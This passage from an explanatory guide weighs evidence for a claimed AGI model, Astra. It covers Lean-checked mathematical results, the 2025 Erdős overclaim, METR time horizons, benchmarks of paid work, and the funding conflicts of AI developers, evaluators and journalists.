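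A fairer version would start with a list of, say, 50 tasks that teachers expect most eight-year-olds to manage, published before anyone tries them on Astra. The children and the model would get the same instructions and the same number of attempts. If most of the children passed a task and Astra kept failing it, even when it was reworded, Walsh would win his bet. The organizers would also have to decide in advance whether to include physical tasks, such as tying shoelaces. Walsh spoke of cognitive abilities, which suggests leaving them out, but his bet was about "things that an eight-year-old can do", and many of those are physical.

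## Judging discoveries and long or paid work

Companies also support AGI claims with evidence other than benchmark scores, such as a solved research problem, a task that would take a person days, or work that a client would pay for. The answer to an unsolved problem can't have leaked beforehand, so discoveries avoid one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks. But companies usually choose which successes to announce, and there may be no answer key to check them against.

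An evaluator who reads that an AI has made a discovery can ask five questions:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Was it already known?
3. Which system produced it?
4. How much did people help?
5. How many attempts failed?

The order saves work, because there is little point in asking who deserves credit for a result that is wrong or old.

### What Lean checks and what it can't

Long proofs are hard to judge, even for experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems whose authors already knew the solutions. Experts thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct, but one that had earlier looked correct turned out to be wrong, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*.

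A proof written in the programming language Lean removes most of this uncertainty, because Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. It rejects a proof with a gap, even if the argument sounds plausible in English. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new results in fields ranging from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, with a Lean proof for each argument.

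Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2. One way to formalize it is "for every n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime". If the translator leaves out "greater than n", the primes 3 and 5 satisfy the statement for every n, and Lean will accept a trivial proof of it. Some mistakes are harder to spot. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula that looks right can mean something else in the code.

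A person therefore still has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, but not the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that for OpenAI's release this means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. OpenAI had labelled the release "agent-reviewed", so when it came out, specialists needed to compare the statements with the problems.

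The lack of a Lean proof is weak evidence that a result is false. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled a question Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Lean's library.

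### The Erdős claim of October 2025

In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

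The list was a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post.

Sellke's wording was accurate for anyone who knew how the site worked. The error came from replacing "listed as open" with "previously unsolved", and one message to Bloom would have caught it. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". That is a little harsh, since finding papers that the site's curator had missed is useful to mathematicians. But it is evidence of skill at searching rather than of the discovery Weil had claimed.

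Even without internet access, a model may reproduce an old solution from its training data, which evaluators could mistake for a discovery. Choosing well-known problems helps more than cutting off access, because specialists are much less likely to have overlooked a solution to one of these than to an obscure problem that few people have tried. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site, favouring those he considered significant and difficult.

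### Which system found it

OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 came from several systems, and only some of them are evidence about the Astra that customers can use.

| Result | System | Evidence about Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance problem, May | An internal model | No |
| Ten results, August | "An internal version of Astra" | Some, but the released version may differ |
| Two results on gaps between primes, September | Astra, with an unclear amount of human help | Yes, for its contribution |
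| Navier–Stokes, September | A stronger internal model found the proof; Astra formalized and checked it | Only of formalizing and checking |
| Five Erdős problems, September | A pre-release version of Astra | Yes, if the released version is similar |

The Navier–Stokes proof would count in Astra's favour only if someone showed that Astra could have found it too. Formalizing a proof is a real achievement, but it is a different skill from finding one, and no customer had access to a single system that had done both.

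An evaluator could test this directly by giving Astra the original problem without internet access. The released model finished training before OpenAI disclosed the proof, so it shouldn't have learned the solution, though later models may have. A failed attempt would be weak evidence, since the model might have succeeded with a larger budget.

The internal model's proof is better evidence that AGI is imminent than that it exists in a released product. It suggests what OpenAI may sell next, though a company can change a model considerably between previewing and releasing it, as OpenAI did with o3.

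### Human help and failed attempts

People can help by choosing a promising problem, suggesting a method, rejecting weak answers or repairing a proof. Help with the writing afterwards matters less. For the ten August results, people used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized them. OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" one of the prime-gap results, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The previous best bound, by the mathematician Julia Stadlmann, was 240. "Helped" could cover anything from one useful lemma to nearly the whole argument, so the proof and the abridged reasoning that OpenAI published are worth reading.

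Prompts can reveal human help that an announcement leaves out. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a prompt that Anthropic used when its Claude model was looking for weaknesses in cryptography: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that somebody was judging the model's ideas and telling it to look for better ones.

Willison also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems its model tried and failed to solve before the August announcement. Ten successes in 12 attempts would show a very different ability from ten in 1,000.

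Epoch AI gave Astra one attempt at each of 68 Erdős problems, without human help and with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. Astra solved two. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Reporting only the successes would make the solutions look about 40 times cheaper than they were.

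Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which it kept separate from the benchmark score. Astra solved three more problems, bringing the total to five. It solved one of the five in all six attempts, and two others in only one attempt out of three. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing. An attempt counted as a failure if Astra didn't produce a Lean proof within the budget, so it may sometimes have reached the right idea without formalizing it.

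Even so, Epoch's results are new solutions to significant problems, whereas Weil's claim failed because the results were not new. Epoch's results also come with a checked proof, a named system and a count of the failures.

### Does solving famous problems show general intelligence?

People who count mathematical discoveries as evidence of general intelligence can argue that a model can't memorize a solution that doesn't exist yet. It has to pursue an argument for hours, find its own mistakes and drop approaches that don't work, which are skills useful well beyond mathematics. Scientific American (2025) made this case about an OpenAI model built for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and described the ability to evaluate ambiguity and nuance as precisely what AGI requires. Asher (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, stressed that the model had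 used no tools and that OpenAI's method was "completely general".

The quality of the later results strengthens this case. The combinatorialist Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on the unit-distance problem, called its solution "an outstanding achievement" in comments published by OpenAI. He found the answer surprising and the argument elegant. It's hard to dismiss such work as recombined training data without saying the same of most human mathematics.

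The main reply is that a problem can be very hard for people without requiring broad abilities, and chess was once the standard example. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because a program can check answers and reward the model millions of times. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A training method can be general in principle and still produce a model that is much better at the tasks it was trained on.

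With a famous problem, people have also already decided that the question is worth asking and what would count as an answer. METR recently asked models to make those decisions themselves by designing new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

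A famous proof found by a model is strong evidence of deep ability and good evidence against the view that models only repeat what they have read. It is much weaker evidence of breadth. The two sides disagree mainly about how far the skill transfers, which an evaluator can test by giving the same model a vague assignment in an unrelated field.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long a model works.

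METR times software engineers and other specialists on a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has these results:

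| Time the task takes people | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

The curve crosses 50% at one hour, so h is 60 minutes. At 15 minutes, t / h is 1/4, and the formula gives 80% only if b is 1. The same values give 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, for the four-hour tasks, so the curve fits all three rows. It predicts success on about 6% of 16-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real results never fit this neatly, so METR uses software to find the h and b that make the observed results most likely.

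The latest figures come from METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

METR (2026) warned in January that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can do half of everything people do in 27 hours. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 making coffee in the real world. Those figures are from older models, but an AGI claim needs the whole range of horizons, not just the longest.

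### Are the tasks and timings good enough?

The main criticisms concern METR's tasks and the people it timed. Most of these criticisms address the version of the test that METR used until the November report.

*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, and that most of these were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning work, which AI companies deliberately train for. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR found the same sensitivity when it left out tasks it had made public. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few optimization tasks that METR thinks the model solved legitimately. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

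In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin makes a broader attack. He estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks in METR's main set carried some risk of contamination. METR's check without public tasks only partly addresses this, because it removes the tasks METR published but not those whose solutions appear elsewhere. Witkin also notes that in the original 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, the half that more closely resembles real work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs.

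Witkin's best point is about the human timings. METR had roughly three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew. It paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for speed. When METR compared such contractors with the engineers who maintained its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. If the same ratio held for the November tasks, a 27-hour task would take someone who knew the project well between 1.5 and 5.5 hours.

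METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its task timings are probably longer than experienced staff would need. It recommends interpreting a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours. That standard is reasonable, but people who quote the time horizon rarely mention it.

METR also argues that the trend matters more than any single horizon. If every timing were five times too long, correcting them would shrink every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time, which would make progress look faster than it is. This was hard to rule out because only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours had measured human times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

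*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human timings to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might still distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

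The evidence for rapid growth on this kind of task is good, but the horizons are rough estimates. Forecasts are even less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four differently shaped growth curves fit the older data equally well but give different dates for future milestones.

Results from real workplaces are much lower. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, about 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's best figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents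 reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap may come from staff giving agents vague or impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. METR's tasks all have a clear goal. But real jobs include vague requests, so someone deciding whether an AI can replace a worker should care about the lower figure.

### Tests of paid work

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam all use paid work but choose and grade it differently. The first two scores in the table predate Astra by about a year.

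| Test | Tasks | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Professionals compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which | Claude Opus 4.1 was as good or better on 47.6% (September 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI) | 240 freelance projects | People compare the AI's work with the original freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it | The agent Manus succeeded on 2.5% (October 2025) |
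| Agents' Last Exam (Berkeley RDI and partners) | More than 1,500 tasks from 55 sub-industries | Programs compare the result with a hidden reference | Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38.2%, Astra 34.2% |

Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out about a month apart. The GDPval scores suggested that AI was close to matching professionals, while the Remote Labor Index scores suggested that it could do hardly any paid work. Most GDPval tasks require a single document, such as a report or a slide deck, and the background material is supplied. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that took people nearly 29 hours on average and included animation, architecture and game design. A client can't use a 3D model that won't open, however good the rest of the work is. An evaluator could support very different views of AI and jobs by choosing which of the two tests to report.

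GDPval scores have risen since, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Berkeley RDI's *Agents' Last Exam* gives an agent full use of a computer and grades what it produces, regardless of method. Its tasks include making visual effects in Adobe After Effects and engineering models in Siemens NX. Automatic grading is consistent and doesn't rely on an AI judge, but it favours tasks whose outcome a program can check. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, the organizers release new public tasks and retire old ones about every six months to limit leaks.

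OpenAI's launch figure of 59.3% for Astra on this test is an average that includes partial credit, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. Astra fully completed only 34.2% of the tasks. The lower figure is usually more relevant to a claim about paid work, because a client may have to pay someone else to finish an incomplete job. The leaderboard also lists an estimated cost of $1,100 for Astra's run and $318 for GPT-6 Sol's. Sol completed 32.2% of the tasks, so a business might well prefer it even though it is the weaker model.

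Agents are improving quickly here too. In June, the leading set-up scored about 26% overall, according to Snorkel AI. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* now lists a score of 75.8, but that score comes from a subset of 122 tasks with its own time limit, so it isn't comparable with Astra's 59.3%.

### How close this comes to "most economically valuable work"

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work, but these tests cover only work that people do on a computer. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that Americans could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. A system that outperformed people in all of these jobs would still cover slightly less than half of all wages. It could pass half by also doing the computer work in other jobs, but nurses, electricians and cooks would still do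 much of their current work.

The charter also requires a system to outperform people. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare the AI's work with a professional's, but Agents' Last Exam grades it only against a hidden reference, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's 34.2% on that test. The tests also don't include much of people's ordinary work, such as finding out what a client wants, dealing with colleagues, or noticing months later that a decision was a mistake.

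A closer test would sample tasks from the whole economy, including physical work, in proportion to the wages paid for them. Professionals and the AI would do the same tasks, and the evaluator would count the cost of supervising the AI and correcting its mistakes against it. That would be expensive, and a cheaper but partial check is to follow businesses that have already given a job to an AI system and count how many have gone back to hiring a person for it a year later.

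## Weighing funding and incentives

Good tests of AI are expensive, and the people who pay for them usually care how the results come out. The people who make AGI claims, and many who dispute them, also have money at stake. An evaluator needs to find out who pays whom and what each payment could have changed. For example, a donor may influence which questions a nonprofit studies but be unable to change a score that anyone can reproduce.

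### What the claimants stand to gain

Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). The company raised $122 billion of that in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, and later filed confidential paperwork for a share listing, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. The Straits Times published *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), a Bloomberg story about plans for another round, 27 days after Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era".

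The timing is weak evidence that Brockman was speaking to investors, though a company in that position wants them to believe it is ahead. The Straits Times also reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by 70% since July, which would attract investors whatever anyone said about AGI. If the claim was meant to raise the price, it didn't work for long. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI had cut its targets to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than expected.

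In the same month as the AGI claim, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for failing its internal safety standards, and Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of concerns about AI safety. Neither decision looks like that of a company that cares only about exciting investors. A cynic could answer that warnings about dangerous AI also advertise its power, but if both boasting and caution count as marketing, the theory fits anything OpenAI might do and can't help an evaluator decide whether Astra is AGI.

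OpenAI's need for money is most likely to affect what the company controls, such as its wording, the launch date and which scores appear side by side, as with 99.9% and 7.8%. OpenAI had much less influence over how Astra played games that were new to it, because ARC Prize ran the test.

Huang was answering a claim by the head of Crusoe. Their companies supply chips and data centres, so both men gain if customers believe that more computing power produces AGI. Neither offered a test result for an evaluator to check, so their statements add almost nothing to the evidence.

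AGI has been part of OpenAI's appeal to investors since before it had much to sell. In an account for the AI Now Institute, the technology journalist Brian Merchant writes that Altman admitted at the end of the 2010s that OpenAI had no real business model. Merchant thinks this was not a great obstacle at the time, because interest rates were very low and investors were used to betting on promises of enormous scale. OpenAI's annualized revenue is now more than $40 billion, so it depends less on the promise of AGI than it did then.

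### The contract that depended on AGI

Until April 2026, OpenAI also had a contract with Microsoft under which reaching AGI would have changed both companies' rights. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through OpenAI's announcements. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

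The charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle a dispute over rights worth billions. An unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly used a financial definition instead. Under that definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). That gave it a reason to say that it had, while Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, had strong reason to object. The profit test somewhat limited the risk of a self-interested declaration, because a company that was losing money would have struggled to argue that it had passed.

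In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, which gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27%. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) described what depended on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, as would the rule that OpenAI sold its API only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
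- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 in either case.

A verified AGI declaration would therefore still have saved OpenAI money and given it more freedom to sell elsewhere, but Microsoft no longer risked immediately losing access to the models.

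Having someone other than the claimant check the claim was an improvement. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticised the companies for publishing no definition, criteria or names. That secrecy would worry any outside evaluator. The Decoder also objected that the companies with the most at stake would decide. That worries me less, since OpenAI and Microsoft wanted opposite answers and each could have watched for bias in the other's favour. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged, still without publishing either.

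OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud company. The announcement contains no reference to AGI or the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Brockman confirmed this in September.

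There is no public evidence that the panel ever met, and the companies probably never formed it. Neither company named a member or announced a ruling, and the panel would have had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, which it hadn't done.

People who suspect OpenAI of claiming AGI to escape its obligations to Microsoft therefore can't use that explanation for Astra. The end of the clause removed both a reason to exaggerate and the only formal check on exaggeration. While the panel arrangement was in force, from October 2025 to April 2026, declaring AGI would have set off a review and probably a fight with Microsoft. By September, Siegler could see no downside for OpenAI in using the term as marketing. A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker risks nothing by making it, so the public learned less from Brockman's remark than it would have from a formal declaration under the old contract.

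### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI discloses more about its funding than most evaluators do. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The largest, $22.7 million in October 2026, came from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the foundation that manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation's listed grants to Epoch since 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount, so Epoch would find this donor very hard to replace.

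Coefficient Giving believes that AI could speed up science and economic growth but could also pose unprecedented risks. A donor with that view may be more eager to fund research on how fast AI is advancing than on, say, why offices are slow to adopt it. Its money could therefore affect what Epoch studies, but it is much less likely to affect whether Lean accepts a proof.

Money from people worried about AI does not necessarily balance money from people selling it, because both groups have a reason to prefer evidence of progress. A high score on a hard test helps a company advertise its model and helps a campaigner argue that the model is dangerous.

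Epoch also does paid work for the companies whose models it tests. The work it lists includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a 2026 evaluation of DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician". OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath. In 2026 it also paid for a program that checks solutions to open problems and for an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch doesn't say how much these clients paid, and it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Epoch says that before accepting work, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence.

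Epoch has a reason to avoid upsetting its clients, because they can decide not to hire it again. OpenAI paid for an audit that presumably led to version 2 of FrontierMath, and the new version left the rankings broadly the same. If Epoch had favoured OpenAI, one would expect OpenAI's models to have gained more than the others.

Epoch also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares, as part of a diversified portfolio, because it expects them to gain most in the situations where its work matters most. This means Epoch gets a little richer when investors become more excited about AI. One benchmark result is unlikely to move share prices much, so the effect on Epoch's judgement is probably small, but readers can't tell how small because Epoch doesn't give the size of the holdings.

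### Who paid for FrontierMath

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the announcement but got it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3's FrontierMath score in December. Even then, Epoch didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

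An Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized in January 2025. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch later acknowledged that it could at least have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it. Some of them might have refused to help if they had known.

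OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and could see the solutions to all but the 50 held out. This raised the concern that it had trained o3 on them. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, but outsiders can't read or enforce a verbal agreement. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't rule out other uses. For example, a developer could run several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that did best, which would raise the score without any problem entering the training data.

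Epoch accepted OpenAI's money but kept the right to test any model and publish the result. It used that right in April 2025, when it published a score for the released o3 that was far below the one OpenAI had presented. However, Epoch can't share the commissioned problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so a rival company or a sceptical professor can't inspect most of the test.

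Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its client list includes OpenAI's payments in 2026, which is partial evidence that it has kept the promise.

### ARC Prize and METR

ARC Prize's founders funded it at first, and individual donors, including the economist Tyler Cowen, later joined them. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, five AI laboratories also donated money to make more games, build the software and help researchers use the test. ARC Prize says donations do not affect how it tests models or verifies scores.

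The first results support this, since every leading model, including those of donors, scored below 1% in March 2026. Money could more easily influence decisions that have no single right answer. In April, ARC Prize changed its scoring rule in a way that slightly raised models' scores, and in September it began publishing results from a second harness, with which Astra did far better. Donors with models on the leaderboard would have welcomed both changes, but there is no evidence that any donor asked for them. ARC Prize gave technical reasons for both and kept publishing the scores from the standard harness.

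ARC Prize has recruited four academics to audit its work: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Guy Van den Broeck of the University of California, Los Angeles, Vishal Misra of Columbia, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. They are supposed to oversee testing on the hidden questions, check that the method is fair, and help write guidelines for other testers. Their stated duties do not include publishing a report on any particular score. An evaluator who relies on the 99.9% could ask whether the panel reviewed the second harness and what it concluded.

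METR gets most of its income from donations, including from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of their models.

METR has become stricter about money from individuals. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations from employees of leading AI companies. Barnes also admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free access as an example.

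METR would have trouble doing its work without the free access, and a company that disliked a report could give it less access next time, or none. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude took place under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and asks people not to call those tests audits. METR did publish a report on its later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's staff had to approve the text.

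Careers can also create incentives. METR recruits people who might otherwise work at AI companies, where salaries are much higher, and some of its staff may want such a job later. Those staff would have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and a rule about donations doesn't remove that incentive.

Readers can't always see these relationships in full. METR (2026) explains that its confidentiality policy has six levels of secrecy and covers its funding and its relationships with AI companies. But it promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflict of interest it can't avoid.

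Epoch and METR also have ties to each other. Epoch did paid work for METR in 2025 on a software benchmark, and both have received money from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Agreement between them is still informative because they use different methods and data, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two organizations without such ties.

### Critics and their incomes

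Critics of AGI claims also earn money and attention from their views. Marcus writes books and a newsletter about the shortcomings of AI, gives talks and has founded AI companies. For decades he has argued that neural networks need to be combined with systems that follow explicit rules, so he would be proved wrong if language models alone reached AGI. Goertzel leads a rival effort to build AGI. Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, co-founded Ndea, which is trying to reach AGI by a different method from OpenAI's.

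Marcus's comments on FrontierMath show what such incentives might and might not affect. He told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and that OpenAI had deliberately made the model look closer to AGI than it was. Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the answers, but Marcus offered no direct evidence that OpenAI had misled people on purpose. He didn't say that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but demanded that it disclose whether it had. As a well-known sceptic with a newsletter, he has something to gain from strong language, which is a reason to discount his adjectives but not the facts about the contract.

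Subscribers can influence a writer without giving instructions. If they pay for scepticism, the writer may lose some of them by praising a model. Willison also earns money from readers, who get a monthly summary of AI news if they sponsor him for $10 a month. But his income hardly matters when judging his history of the Microsoft clause, because the history consists largely of quotations with links to the originals, and anyone can check it in a few minutes.

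### Who pays for AI journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters, most of them early in their careers, to spend several months covering AI at news organizations, which have included Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and NBC News. Coefficient Giving is the center's largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, has also given it money.

In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who was paying the reporter, and that NBC added a disclosure to the article. Tani writes that OpenAI was unhappy with the funding, not the reporting.

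Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that the center never directs coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. Crosson is right that the source of the reporter's salary doesn't show whether the threats happened. But OpenAI was right that readers should have known about it, and NBC should have disclosed it from the start, because an organization in the story was helping to fund that salary.

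The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a broader accusation. It reviews articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and finds that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects, but it gives no counts and doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. It also acknowledges that some of the fellows' stories were positive.

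The Examiner's better evidence is that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow about a month before announcing major layoffs. When a newsroom is short of money, donors who pay for reporters can decide which subjects get covered, even if they never see an article before publication. Tarbell grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, so this influence is growing, though 16 people are a small part of the press.

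OpenAI gives money to newsrooms too. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* describes a programme that began with five American metropolitan newsrooms. OpenAI and Microsoft together provided $5 million in grants and $5 million in credits for their software. Each newsroom received $500,000 to employ an AI specialist for two years. OpenAI has also given more than $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, and it pays some publishers to use their articles.

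These specialists build tools, such as a search system for the Philadelphia Inquirer's archive, while Tarbell's fellows write about AI, so OpenAI's grants are less likely to shape a particular article. They could still make a publisher reluctant to upset a company that provides both money and software. A reader weighing an article about Astra should look for disclosures about the publisher as well as the writer.

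Conflicts of interest are common enough in this field that they can keep experts from discussing them. When Tani asked a media ethics expert about the Tarbell arrangement, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

### What a motive can prove

People who dismiss a result because of its funding usually reason like this:

1. The evaluator gets money from someone.
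2. That person benefits if the public believes the result.
3. So the result is wrong.

An evaluator's motive to report a high score doesn't show that the score is wrong, because the evaluator would also report a high score if the model deserved it. If motive were enough to refute a claim, the same argument would refute Marcus, METR and OpenAI, but they can't all be wrong about whether Astra is AGI.

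But motives do matter. In medicine, drug trials funded by the manufacturer reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials, and differences in study quality, as usually measured, don't fully explain why. Sponsors can get the result they want through choices that look reasonable, such as what to compare the drug with. An AI company can do much the same through its choice of harness or benchmarks.

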